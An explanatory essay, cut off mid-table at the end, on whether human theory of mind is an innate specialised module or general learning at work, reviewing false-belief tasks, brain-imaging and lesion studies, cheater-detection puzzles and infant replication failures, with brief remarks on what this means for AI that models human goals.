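# Is human social understanding a special module or general intelligence at work, and what follows for AI that models human goals?

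## What does it mean to say that social understanding is a module?

Social cognition is the set of mental processes by which people perceive, interpret and predict one another. Most of it takes no visible effort. A man reaches his front door with a bag of shopping in each arm, stops, and looks down at his coat pocket. A neighbour sees that he wants his keys and that he thinks they are in the pocket. She expects him to put a bag down, and offers to hold it.

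Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how a woman who sees a man standing with bags works out what he wants. Some think that humans evolved mental machinery for understanding people, and that it works in her much as her colour vision does. Others think she reasons from how she has seen people tend to behave, using the same general intelligence she would use to work out why a tap is dripping. Still others compare her skill to reading, which is fast and specialised in adults although nobody is born able to do it. And some think she needs little knowledge about people, because she can imagine standing there with the bags herself and notice what she would want.

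The answer matters in practice to AI researchers. If the skill comes with the human genome, an AI system may lack it, and engineers may be able to build capable systems without it. One proposal, for example, is for an AI that excels at science and engineering but has little or no model of humans. If the skill comes from general learning, a capable machine may acquire it from its data even if no one intended it to. Discussions of AI also often fail to distinguish three things that are present in the scene on the stairs. The neighbour predicts what the man will do, knows what he wants, and cares enough to help. A burglar watching from the landing could predict what the man will do and know what he wants just as well without caring about him.

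### Theory of mind and the Sally-Anne story

Theory of mind, or mentalising, is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to people and to predict their behaviour from them. On the standard reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), it requires at least representing a type of mental state (such as a belief or a desire), representing its content (such as "the keys are in the pocket"), and understanding how such states combine to produce an action. The word "theory" can be misleading, since some researchers deny that the ability depends on a theory.

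The usual test is the false-belief task, which checks whether someone can predict what a person who believes something untrue will do. In the best-known version, an experimenter acts out a story with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back and wants her marble, and the experimenter asks where she will look for it.

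An adult answers "in the basket". Most three-year-olds answer "in the box", where the marble really is, and children in Western samples usually begin to get it right at around four. The test depends on Sally being wrong. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child could answer correctly just by saying where it was. Once Anne has moved it, the marble's real location is the wrong answer, and the child has to consider what Sally believes to get the right one.

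Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task in 1983. In their story, a boy called Maxi is out when his mother moves his chocolate from one cupboard to another, and children are asked where he will look for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of their three-to-four-year-olds answered correctly. A 2001 review drew on 178 studies. Critics object that the task makes the child a spectator answering questions about a stranger. Passing shows that a child can work out a false belief when an adult asks, but not how often children do so when they play or argue.

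### What else the task demands

In psychology, the technical counterpart of "general intelligence" is *g*, the statistical factor behind the positive correlations between scores on different mental tests. People who score above average on one kind of test tend to score above average on others, whether the tests use words, numbers or shapes. This factor describes how people differ from one another and does not by itself identify any mechanism in the head.

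Executive function is closer to a mechanism. It covers the control processes of inhibition (holding back a response), working memory (keeping information in mind while using it) and task switching. These processes are domain-general, meaning they work on any subject matter, whereas a domain-specific process works on only one kind, such as minds or faces.

The Sally-Anne task requires all three control processes. The child has to keep the order of events in mind, hold back the tempting answer "box", and switch from her own view of the scene to Sally's. A child who understands belief might therefore still answer wrongly because her control is weak.

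*Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities, volume II* (Dowker and Frye, 2025) describes two recent studies that tried to separate these ingredients. De Villiers and de Villiers tested 258 children aged three to five on three occasions. Vocabulary, general language development, inhibition and a grasp of sentences like "Sally thinks that the marble is in the basket" all contributed to success, and by the last session the grasp of these sentences mattered most. Li and Leung tested 150 Mandarin-speaking children. Executive function no longer predicted success on simple false-belief questions once they controlled for language as well as age, but it still predicted success on harder questions about what one person thinks another person thinks.

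These results are compatible with both views. A defender of a module can reply that children need language and self-control to pass the test, and that understanding belief is a separate ability which the test measures only indirectly. An opponent can reply that once language and self-control are accounted for, little remains for a module to explain. Correlations are a poor way to decide between them because they reflect only differences among children, and a mechanism that worked identically in every child would produce no differences.

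The findings in adults are messier. Montgomery and colleagues, also in Dowker and Frye's collection, gave 207 adults a series of advanced theory-of-mind tasks. Three of the tasks correlated rather weakly with one another but shared a common factor, which was more closely related to vocabulary than to executive function. Vocabulary scores are among the better indicators of *g*, so general intelligence may account for part of the link. The weak correlations also fit a doubt Dowker and Frye raise about whether theory of mind is a single ability.

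### Fodor's module

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave "module" its technical meaning in a book of 1983. He listed nine marks, which run roughly as follows in the gloss of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009):

| Mark | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity | The system handles a narrow class of inputs | Colour, faces, voices |
| Mandatory operation | The right stimulus switches it on, whatever the person wishes | An English speaker cannot hear English as mere noise |
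| Limited central access | The person is aware of the result but not of the steps | We grasp what a sentence means without noticing how |
| Speed | It finishes in about half a second or less | Matching a picture to a description |
| Informational encapsulation | It draws only on its input and its own store of information | Two equal lines go on looking unequal after one has measured them |
| Shallow outputs | It delivers simple categories | "Dog" or "chair", but not "proton" |
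| Fixed neural architecture | It has its own circuitry in the brain | Proposed areas for colour and for motion |
| Characteristic breakdown | Damage can remove it and spare the rest | Loss of face recognition alone |
| Characteristic development | It matures in a set order and at a set pace | First words at about 12 months, complex grammar at about 24 |

A system counts as a module for Fodor if it has most of these marks to an appreciable degree. Encapsulation weighs the most.

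The neighbour on the stairs reads the man's glance quickly, can hardly help doing so, and could not list the steps, all of which are marks of a module. But her reading fits encapsulation much less well, because other knowledge can change it. She would take the same glance differently if she had heard that a locksmith changed the man's lock that morning, or that the man keeps his phone in that pocket, and almost anything else she knows might matter too. Fodor used this openness to other knowledge to argue that the systems people use to settle what to believe are not modular. He confined modules to perception and language, where a system can do its job with limited information.

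It is slightly odd, then, that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Fodor among those who favour a theory-of-mind module. The two positions are compatible if the module supplies only a quick first interpretation ("he wants something in that pocket") and leaves the rest to ordinary reasoning. But such a limited module would explain only part of social understanding.

### The looser sense

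Fodor designed his account for systems such as vision and touch. In *The Mind is a System of Selected Modules*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that extending it to theory of mind means modifying it a great deal. He ends up requiring only that damage can impair a module separately and that the rest of the mind cannot inspect its workings.

Evolutionary psychologists also drop most of the checklist. Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, hold that all normal human minds develop circuits that are "functionally specialized and, frequently, domain-specific", some of which let people understand the actions and intentions of others. They argue against the view that the mind is a few general-purpose mechanisms, such as learning and induction, that work the same way on any content. Cosmides and Tooby (2013) later compared the mind's parts to expert systems, AI programs that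 each contain the concepts and decision rules of one speciality.

Barrett and Kurzban's *Modularity in Cognition* (2006) gives the fullest defence of this usage. They define a module as a mechanism that evolved to do a particular job and that accepts particular kinds of input. It need not be automatic, encapsulated, or confined to one spot in the brain. They compare it to an internet search engine, which does one specialised job but has access to the whole internet. A social module of this sort could use the news about the locksmith.

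There are two arguments for expecting the mind to contain such mechanisms. The first is that natural selection would have favoured them, because our ancestors faced the same problems repeatedly and a purpose-built mechanism solves a recurring problem faster and more reliably than a general one. The second is that any behaviour fits endlessly many explanations, and a mechanism with built-in assumptions about what people generally want can ignore nearly all of them.

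The philosopher Richard Samuels has answered both arguments for modules, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on modularity recounts. He objects that a few general problem-solvers with a library of specialised programs might do as well as many specialised devices, and that a system can have access to everything a person knows without searching through all of it. Without further evidence, I doubt the arguments can overcome these objections in the social case. The arguments give good reason to think the neighbour needs assumptions about people, but they don't show whether she inherited or learned them.

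Barrett and Kurzban, who use the looser sense, are willing to treat even working memory, the textbook example of a general ability, as a set of specialised parts. They conclude that asking whether a system "is or is not" modular is not useful, and would rather ask what information it takes in and what it does with it. That is sensible advice, but almost nobody could deny that social understanding is modular under such a broad definition. A middle definition, which leaves room for disagreement, is that a module is a domain-specific mental mechanism that runs largely on its own. Some writers add that it must also be innate.

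### Specialised or innate?

That addition causes much of the confusion because it combines the question of whether the mechanism is specialised for minds with the question of whether it is innate, meaning specified by the genome rather than learned.

Sperber (2001), in *In defense of massive modularity*, asks whether the distinctive ways people think about some subjects rest on autonomous mechanisms or on more general abilities used in a domain-specific fashion. Neither answer about specialisation settles the question of innateness. Writing is far too recent for evolution to have produced a mechanism for reading, yet Barrett and Kurzban think it plausible that practice gives a reader one. If so, an injury could take away her ability to read but spare her recognition of other objects. This would show that reading had become specialised in her brain, but nothing about her genes. Working memory,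 by contrast, is presumably not learned, yet it works on any subject.

Crossing the two questions gives four positions:

| | The genome specifies it | Learning builds it |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved for minds | Innate module (Leslie, Baron-Cohen) | Culturally learned skill (Heyes) |
| Shared with other thinking | Simulation by one's own mind (Goldman) | Theory-building by the child (Gopnik) |

Alan Leslie and Simon Baron-Cohen hold that children inherit a mechanism that contains the core concepts of mental states. Experience triggers and tunes this mechanism, but children do not have to learn what a belief is. Baron-Cohen's proposal that autism involves damage to this mechanism made the idea famous.

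Cecilia Heyes agrees that adults have a specialised mechanism for mind-reading but denies that they inherit it genetically. She thinks children learn mind-reading from their culture, as they learn to read print, so it may differ between societies.

Alison Gopnik compares children to scientists. In her view, they observe people, form a theory about why people act as they do, and revise it when it fails, using the same reasoning they apply to the rest of the world. They come to understand that a belief can be false through one of these revisions.

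Alvin Goldman thinks people use their own minds as models of other minds. On his account, a child who is asked where Sally will look for her marble pretends that she put it in the basket herself and has seen nothing since. She decides where she would look given those pretend beliefs, without acting on the decision, and attributes that decision to Sally.

The four positions do not fit the table perfectly. Gopnik holds that children start life with a basic theory of mind, so they have something innate to revise. In Goldman's account, someone simulating another mind reuses machinery that is presumably innate, but she still needs the concept of a belief to attribute one to Sally, and she has to get that concept from somewhere. Barrett and Kurzban belong in the top row but only loosely in the left-hand column, since they ask that a module develop reliably in a normal environment, even if that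 environment supplies much of the information. The four positions are also compatible. A child could inherit a bias towards watching faces and hands, learn most of what she knows about belief from conversation, and imagine herself in Sally's place when the story gets complicated.

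## Does the adult brain have machinery reserved for thinking about other minds?

Researchers look for brain machinery reserved for thinking about other minds by scanning people while they think about what someone believes and seeing which parts of the brain become more active. The usual method is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of neurons. But the Sally-Anne story also requires language and executive function, which involve brain activity too. To isolate the activity that comes from thinking about beliefs, researchers have to compare the story with another that makes the same demands but has no mind in it.

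### The outdated photograph

The psychologist Deborah Zaitchik devised such a story for children in 1990. In a version for adults, someone photographs an apple on a tree. While the film is being developed, the wind knocks the apple down. The reader has to say where the apple is in the finished picture.

In the photograph, the apple is still on the branch, although the real apple is now on the ground. As in the story of Sally's marble, something records how the world is, the world changes, and the reader must answer from the record. The two stories make similar demands on memory and self-control, but only the belief story involves what someone thinks. If part of the brain works harder on beliefs than on photographs, those shared demands are unlikely to be the reason.

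Saxe and Kanwisher (2003), in *People thinking about thinking people*, used this control to study the temporo-parietal junction (TPJ), the area above and behind each ear where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. In their first experiment, 25 adults read short stories. In one, a boy spends hours tearing newspaper into strips for an art project, and his mother throws the strips away while he is out. In another, a pot of water stays on a low heat overnight and is empty by morning. Readers have to infer the mother's mistake in the first story and evaporation in the second. In 22 of the 25 readers, the TPJ was more active for the stories about mistaken people than for those about physical events. It was also more active for descriptions of ordinary actions, such as a woman walking around a crane that blocks the pavement, than for descriptions of objects, so the response did not depend on a false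 belief.

A second experiment used the photograph stories with 28 adults, seven of whom had taken part in the first. Belief stories activated the TPJ more than photograph stories did. This was probably not just because the belief stories were harder, since people took slightly longer over the photograph questions (2.8 seconds against 2.6). Fourteen of the participants also read descriptions of what people looked like and stories about what characters wanted. The stories about wants raised activity in the TPJ. A description of a very tall woman raised it no more than a description of the solar system did, so the area was not responding merely to the mention of a person.

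But photographs also raised activity. In the seven people who did both experiments, activity rose about 1.6 percent above its resting level for beliefs and 0.7 percent for photographs.

Josef Perner and Susan Leekam have also objected that an outdated photograph isn't false. It accurately shows the tree as it was, whereas Sally is wrong about where her marble is now. A signpost turned the wrong way is a closer match, because it misinforms people about the present. The objection is fair, but it does not remove the effect. *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind* (Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2009) reports that earlier work found a stronger response to false beliefs than to closely matched stories about false maps and signs.

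### The dispute over attention

A more serious challenge came from studies of attention that did not involve thinking about other people. These had repeatedly found activity in the right TPJ when something appeared in an unexpected place. Damage there often causes spatial neglect, in which patients fail to notice things on their left.

Mitchell, in *Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind* (2008), tested the same 20 people on thinking about beliefs and on redirecting attention. They read stories about beliefs and stories about photographs. They also did a task in which an arrow pointed to one of two boxes, an asterisk appeared in one of them, and they pressed a key to show which box it was in. On a quarter of the trials the arrow pointed to the wrong box, so they had to redirect their attention.

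Mitchell first located the part of the right TPJ that was more active for beliefs than for photographs, then measured its activity during the arrow task. It was more active when the arrow had misled people, both in the group average and when he located the area separately in each of the 18 people in whom he could find it. He concluded that reading beliefs and redirecting attention may depend on a common process, but he did not say what it was. One candidate is letting go of one's current view of a scene to adopt another.

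Mitchell's figures give some reason for caution. Across his 18 individual areas, activity differs by an average of about 0.52 on his scale between belief and photograph stories, and by about 0.03 between misleading and correct arrows. The comparison is biased towards beliefs, since he chose the areas because they responded to beliefs, and a 14-second story is very different from the flash of an asterisk. Still, such a small attention effect could have come from neighbouring tissue.

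Scholz and colleagues, who included Saxe, tested that possibility. An fMRI scan divides the brain into small blocks and gives one reading for each, so two areas that share a block look like one. Mitchell's blocks had about 14 times the volume of those Scholz's team used. Scholz's team scanned 21 adults on similar tasks and found that peak activity for attention lay 6 to 10 millimetres above peak activity for beliefs. In the 11 people who showed a clear response to both tasks, an average of only 3 percent of the active tissue responded to both.

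They also reproduced Mitchell's result. When they averaged over the whole belief area, it still responded to misleading arrows. Averaging can produce this effect even if only a little tissue at the edge responds to both tasks, so the two papers' data conflict less than their titles suggest. But the attention task produced a faint response, and nearly half of the participants dropped out of the individual comparison, which weakens the reply. A faint response passes the statistical threshold in fewer places, which makes any overlap look smaller than it is.

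Later work suggests that both sides were partly right. Igelström, Webb and colleagues (2016), in *Topographical Organization of Attentional, Social, and Memory Processes*, gave people five tasks known to activate the TPJ. One upper part of the right TPJ was active in all five and was closely linked to the brain's general control network. Other parts were specific to attention or to beliefs. *Unveiling the Role of Theory of Mind* (2025) describes a meta-analysis by Krall and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion. The front of the right TPJ seems to take part in both redirecting attention and reading minds, and the back only in reading minds, particularly in false-belief tasks.

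### What brain damage adds

Brain scans cannot show whether an area is necessary for a task, because an area may become active during the task and contribute little to it, just as people move their hands while talking on the phone. To find out, researchers study people who have lost that area.

The medial prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead where the two halves of the brain meet, is repeatedly active in scans of people thinking about minds. Yet a patient known as G.T., whom Bird and colleagues described in 2004, could still reason about minds normally after a rare stroke damaged this region on both sides. *Schizophrenia as a Disorder of Social Communication* (2012) notes that G.T.'s injury coincided with the area that several scanning studies had identified, and that other patients with damage confined to this region have also shown no impairment in reasoning about minds. Either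 the region is not necessary for this reasoning, or other areas can take over from it.

The best-known cases of TPJ damage come from Dana Samson, Ian Apperly and colleagues, who in 2004 described three patients with damage on the left side. In their test, which used little language, a woman sees which of two boxes contains a hidden object and leaves the room. A man swaps the boxes, and the woman comes back and points to the wrong one. The patient, who has not seen where the object is, can find it only by realising that her belief is out of date. Because the patient doesn't know the object's location in advance, they don't have to ignore that knowledge, as they would in the Sally-Anne task. The three patients failed this test but did well on control questions that put similar demands on memory and inhibition.

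These patients may have failed the belief task because it needs more of some general ability than the control task does, so their results don't establish that they had lost a belief mechanism in the left TPJ. The results are a single dissociation, in which someone fails one task and passes another, and this pattern can easily arise without separate mechanisms. A man with a weak arm may be able to lift a cup but not a suitcase, even though he uses the same muscles for both, because the suitcase is heavier.

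A double dissociation, in which each of two patients passes the task the other fails, is better evidence because it rules out the possibility that one task is harder for everybody. Researchers have something like this for theory of mind and executive function. According to *On the (lack of) association between theory of mind and executive functions* (2020), patient G.T. had severe problems with executive function but normal theory of mind, roughly the reverse of the pattern in Samson's patients. The same paper cites a systematic review of 24 studies of patients with acquired brain disorders. The review concluded that the two abilities may share some mechanisms but are distinct.

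This separates thinking about other minds from self-control, but it does not show that any part of the brain is reserved for thinking about minds. The patients might have lost a broader ability to think about representations of any kind, including photographs. Apperly, Samson and Humphreys (2005) argued in *Domain-specificity and theory of mind* that the patient data did not clearly support a domain-specific or modular system.

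Apperly and colleagues (2007) then tested this in 11 patients with brain damage, using a photograph test designed to match the two-box belief test. Each patient either passed both tests or failed both. Some of those who failed both did well on control tasks that needed just as much executive function. They seem to have lost the ability to keep what a representation shows separate from what is true, which is narrower than general intelligence but wider than theory of mind.

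The result counts against a module for thinking about minds, but it isn't decisive. Strokes and head injuries destroy far more than a few millimetres of tissue, so if the areas for beliefs and for other representations lie side by side, as those for beliefs and attention seem to, most injuries that damage one will also damage the other. People may also fail a test of outdated photographs for more than one reason.

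During some operations to remove tumours, surgeons keep patients awake and deliberately disrupt a much smaller area by applying a weak current to the exposed brain. *Intracranial Recordings in Epilepsy* (2025) describes a study in which five such patients had to choose the mental state expressed by a photograph of someone's eyes. Stimulating part of the right frontal lobe, the inferior frontal gyrus, made them choose wrongly, which shows that the area contributes to the task. But recognising an expression differs from working out a belief, so we can't infer from this result how the patients would have interpreted the case of the woman with the two boxes.

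### Apart from language and general problem-solving

Children's grasp of language strongly predicts their success on false-belief tasks, but in the adult brain, language and theory of mind mostly use different areas. *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* (2022) reports a study of 43 people who listened to stories and dialogues about people's thoughts, watched silent films about people's thoughts, or listened to a factual text. Activity in the theory-of-mind network, which includes the TPJ and the medial prefrontal cortex, tracked the stories and silent films closely but the factual text only weakly. Activity in the language network tracked speech more strongly than silent film.

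The separation appears early. For *Functional dissociation of language and theory of mind in the developing superior temporal lobe* (*Communications Biology*, 2026), Kelly Hiersche, David Osher and Zeynep Saygin scanned 42 children aged three to nine, some more than once, and 28 adults. According to Neuroscience News' *Language and Empathy Have Distinct Origins in the Developing Brain*, the children listened to sentences in one scan and watched a silent cartoon in another. The researchers compared the sentences with nonsense words, and cartoon moments that called for thinking about characters' minds with moments when characters were in pain.

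Hiersche and colleagues found that language and theory of mind activated different parts of the upper temporal lobe, mainly on the left for language and on the right for theory of mind. They found no sign that the two areas start out mixed together and separate with age, whether they compared younger children with older ones or followed the same child over time. Both areas do keep specialising, however. Gweon, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2012), in *Theory of Mind Performance in Children Correlates With Functional Specialization*, found that the TPJ's response became more specific to thoughts between the ages of five and eleven. Even a three-year-old has had three years of practice with people, so neither study shows that the specialisation is innate.

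Separating theory of mind from general problem-solving is harder, because the control network, a set of areas that support executive function, becomes active in almost any demanding task. Part of this network lies in the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the sides of the frontal lobes. *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* (2026) maps this region one person at a time. Theory of mind and language each activated patches next to the control network but separate from it. The patches vary slightly in location from person to person, so averaging across a group blurs their boundaries. The same blurring made beliefs and attention look inseparable in the TPJ.

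*The neural basis of naturalistic semantic and social cognition* (2024), however, reviews evidence that thinking about people overlaps in the brain with general knowledge of what words and things mean, particularly at the front of the temporal lobes, and that both rely on a shared control network. For example, to work out what Emily believes about John's car, a reader needs to know that a Porsche is worth boasting about, which takes knowledge of cars as well as minds.

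### Catching cheats

The evidence so far concerns beliefs and desires, but some evolutionary psychologists think the brain also has specialized mechanisms for other social tasks. Cosmides and Tooby (1997), in *Dissecting the computational architecture of social inference mechanisms*, describe a possible "faculty of social cognition" that would include a theory-of-mind mechanism, a detector of eye direction and procedures for reasoning about social exchange. They argue for separate mechanisms partly because assuming that intentions cause movement is useful for predicting people but misleading for predicting rocks. To identify such a mechanism, they say, researchers should show that it has many features suited to one problem, and that these features are unlikely to have arisen by chance and are not a by-product of something else.

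Their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason invented in the 1960s. Four cards on a table show D, F, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

Only a D without a 3 would break the rule, so the cards to turn over are D and 7. Most people choose D alone, or D and 3. Turning over the 3 is useless, because the rule does not say what should be behind a 3. Usually fewer than a quarter of people get it right, and in many studies only about a tenth do.

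In another version of the problem, a police officer is in a bar where the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Each card stands for one customer, with the customer's drink on one side and age on the other.

| Letters and numbers | Drinking rule | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|
| D | Beer | Yes: the other side could break the rule |
| F | Coke | No: the rule does not cover this case |
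| 3 | Age 22 | No: nothing on the other side could break the rule |
| 7 | Age 16 | Yes: the other side could break the rule |

The logic is the same, but when Richard Griggs and James Cox gave this version to students in Florida in 1982, about three-quarters of them solved it.

Students know about drinking laws, so familiarity might explain their success. Cosmides therefore tested people on an invented rule that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. In one story, cassava was a privilege reserved for married men, who wore tattoos. In another, the rule described which foods grew where tattooed men lived. In results she published in 1989, about 75 percent of people solved the puzzle with the first story and about 21 percent with the second. When she reversed some rules of exchange so that the logically correct cards were no longer the ones that would expose a cheat, most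 people still chose the cards that would.

Cosmides and Tooby take this as evidence of a mechanism for detecting people who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. In 1995, Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued instead that people hardly reason about the cards at all. People work out the speaker's point, as they do in any conversation, and choose the cards that seem relevant to it. A drinking rule exists to stop children drinking, so a child with a beer comes to mind at once, whereas nothing about the letter D makes people think of a D without a 3. If this is right, a puzzle without any cheats should become easy once its story draws attention to the case that breaks the rule. Sperber and colleagues wrote such a puzzle about a faulty machine that prints numbers and letters on cards, and more than half of their participants solved it.

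This shows that people can do well on the puzzle without a cheat detector, but not that they lack one. Valerie Stone and colleagues, including Cosmides and Tooby, looked for better evidence in a patient, R.M., and published his case in 2002. A bicycle accident had damaged his orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, and cut off the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, from much of its input. They gave him puzzles about rules of exchange, where breaking the rule meant cheating, and puzzles about safety rules, such as wearing a mask when working with toxic gas. R.M. got about 70 percent of the safety puzzles right, much like healthy people, but only 39 percent of the exchange puzzles. Healthy people did about equally well on both.

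This result is hard for Sperber and colleagues to explain, since a worker without a mask should come to mind as readily as someone who hasn't paid. It is also a stronger single dissociation than most, because healthy people find the exchange puzzles no harder than the safety ones. But Stone and colleagues had no patient with the opposite pattern, and two puzzles can be equally hard for different reasons, so damage to some general ability could affect one more than the other.

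Even if R.M. had lost a mechanism for detecting cheaters, his case would not show that theory of mind is a module, because people can sometimes spot a broken rule without thinking about anyone's beliefs. A police officer who sees a 16-year-old with a beer can tell that he is breaking the rule without considering what he believes, as long as the officer knows the drinking age, the boy's age and what he is drinking.

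### How much specialisation the evidence supports

On the middle definition, a module is domain-specific and runs largely on its own. The scans support partial domain specificity well. In most adults, some tissue responds much more to reasoning about thoughts than to closely matched reasoning about photographs, and it lies apart from the networks for language and control. The evidence that it runs on its own is much weaker. Part of the right TPJ is also active during tasks that have nothing to do with minds, people still need memory and self-control to answer questions about beliefs, and Apperly's patients did not lose the ability to reason about beliefs while keeping it for photographs. Adults seem to have a partly specialised system that depends on control processes they also use for other tasks.

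## Is the specialisation innate or learned?

Brain scans do not show how the regions adults use to think about beliefs became specialised. To separate inheritance from experience, researchers have studied babies, who have had less time to learn, and deaf people who grew up with little access to conversation.

### Babies who seem to track beliefs

If children inherit the concept of belief, they might have it long before they can answer a question about Sally. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon published a nonverbal test for 15-month-olds, based on babies' tendency to look longer at events that surprise them. The babies watched an actor put a toy in one of two boxes. In one condition, the toy then moved to the other box while the actor could not see, before she reached into one of the boxes. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* reports that the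 babies looked longer when she reached into the box that now held the toy than when she reached into the one where she had left it. Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that the babies expected her to act on her false belief.

Two years later, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra used anticipatory looking, which records where a child looks just before someone acts. Two-year-olds watched films of a woman behind a panel with two windows and a box below each. In the practice films, a bear puppet hid a ball in one of the boxes while she watched. The windows lit up, a sound played, and she reached through a window to get the ball. In the test film, a phone rang, she turned away, and the puppet took the ball out of the scene. Then the windows lit up and the film froze.

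The film came in two versions. In one, the woman saw the ball go into the left-hand box and then into the right-hand one before she turned away. In the other, she saw it go into the left-hand box, and the puppet moved it to the right-hand one behind her back before removing it. A child who looked at the ball's last hiding place would be correct in the first version and wrong in the second. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021) notes that the original team tested 36 children and analysed 20. Most of the 20 looked at the window matching where the woman believed the ball was.

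If these results hold, children can track beliefs before anyone could have explained beliefs to them. That would count heavily against Heyes's view that children learn mind-reading from their culture. It would count less against Gopnik's view, because a 15-month-old has had 15 months to learn by watching people. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) take the nativist side, reviewing evidence that infants reason about what people want, know and falsely believe, and expect people to act efficiently and in line with those mental states.

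### The failed replications

Other laboratories have had trouble replicating these results. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, tried Southgate's method on 48 two- and three-year-olds and did not find the effect. They then fixed their method and analysis in advance, tested 78 children aged 25 months, and again did not find it.

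Southgate and Csibra then joined Kampis and colleagues in a direct replication that used the original films. The team tested 160 two-year-olds in Copenhagen and Budapest and excluded 70 for inattention, procedural errors or a lack of usable looks in the test. Of the other 90, only 49 looked ahead to the correct window in the second practice film, in which the woman knew where the ball was. Of those 49, 22 looked to the correct side in the test film, no better than chance.

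The practice film is more revealing, because only 54 percent of the children looked ahead correctly even when nobody held a false belief. The method was therefore failing to draw out predictions of any kind. Kampis and colleagues conclude that it cannot be used as evidence that two-year-olds have theory of mind, but they do not conclude that two-year-olds lack it.

Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave 66 two-year-olds four kinds of wordless test. They did not replicate the earlier findings from anticipatory looking or from a task in which children communicated with an adult. Some attempts to repeat looking-time studies like Onishi and Baillargeon's have succeeded, some have partly succeeded and some have failed.

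The largest test so far comes from ManyBabies 2, a collaboration that includes Baillargeon as well as researchers whose replications had failed. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, analysed data from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. They asked whether people's looks differ between a character who knows something and one who does not, not the harder question of whether people track false beliefs.

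The full manuscript appears in Zimmer (2025), *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*. Viewers watch cartoons in which a mouse runs through a forked tunnel and hides in a box by one of the two exits, and a bear follows it. In four practice films, the bear sees which box the mouse enters and comes out on that side. In the test films, the mouse hides in one box and then moves to the other. The bear either watches the move or stands outside with its back turned and sees none of the hiding. The bear then enters the tunnel, and the film freezes for four seconds while a camera or eye-tracker records which exit the viewer looks at.

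As the researchers expected, adults spent more of their looking time on the exit near the mouse when the bear knew where the mouse was (about 58 percent, by the study's statistical estimates) than when it did not (about 38 percent). Toddlers showed the opposite pattern, with estimates of about 56 percent when the bear knew and 66 percent when it did not.

The team suggests several explanations. Adults often glanced back at the bear while it watched the mouse switch boxes, but toddlers mostly watched the mouse and may have lost track of what the bear had seen. They may also have grown bored with a fifth film in which the bear watched the mouse hide. A more generous explanation is that the toddlers understood the bear's ignorance and expected the mouse to help it by giving some sign from the box. The team thought of these explanations after seeing the data and has yet to test them. For now,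 anticipatory looking does not show that toddlers register even ignorance, which is easier to grasp than false belief.

Other methods continue to produce positive results. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, studied 118 toddlers aged 15 months who watched characters open boxes for someone who wanted a toy. When the characters had seen the toy move, the toddlers preferred the one who opened the box containing it. When the characters had not seen it move, the toddlers preferred the one who opened the toy's old box, which would have helped only if the toy had still been there. In *Seeing the World From Others' Perspective*, another person's belief about an object affected how 14-month-olds searched for it. Dolan (2024), in *18-month-olds tailor communication to others' knowledge, new study finds*, describes infants who pointed to tell a partner something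 the partner didn't know, although this requires them to notice only the partner's ignorance. These studies deserve some weight, but Southgate's result also looked convincing until larger samples failed to reproduce it.

### What else could explain the early results

Even a solid result would not show that babies understand belief. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) point out that children could pass some of the tasks by tracking only what others do and do not know. A baby who notices that the actor did not see the toy being moved might expect her to look in the wrong place, without working out where she thinks the toy is.

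Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed in 2009 that people have two systems for tracking what others believe. One develops early and works quickly with little effort. It records only where a person last encountered an object, which is enough to predict that she will go back there. The other develops later, depends on language and executive function, and represents beliefs as beliefs. They compare this with number, since babies can tell 8 dots from 16 long before they can count.

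The simple record should fail when someone is wrong about what an object is rather than where it is. A woman who knows that Clark Kent is in the kitchen may not know that Superman is there, but a record of objects and places cannot capture this difference. In 2013, Jason Low and Joseph Watts tested this with an object that was blue on one side and red on the other. Children's and adults' eye movements correctly anticipated what a character would do when he was mistaken about the object's location, but not when he was mistaken about its identity, although the adults still answered correctly when asked aloud. But Rose Scott and Baillargeon had reported in 2009 that 18-month-olds could follow what was happening when someone mistook one toy penguin for another. If they were right, the early ability is richer than the two-systems account allows.

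Heyes thinks the babies may not be tracking mental states. Her alternative, "submentalising", is that general processes of attention and memory produce behaviour that looks like mind-reading. Babies may look longer at a scene simply because its colours and movements differ more from what they remember. *Interest contagion* similarly proposes that babies remember an object's position better if the actor was paying attention to it at the time.

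Heyes and colleagues tested the idea on adults in 2014. Earlier work had found that people counting dots in a picture of a room were slower if a figure in the room could see only some of the dots, which suggested that they took the figure's view automatically. Heyes's team replaced the figure with an arrow and found the same delay. An arrow has no viewpoint, so the delay could arise simply because the figure or arrow directs attention to one side.

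| Account | What lies behind the early results | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Early concept of belief (Leslie, Baillargeon) | The baby represents the actor's false belief | Success with any kind of false belief, once the task is easy enough |
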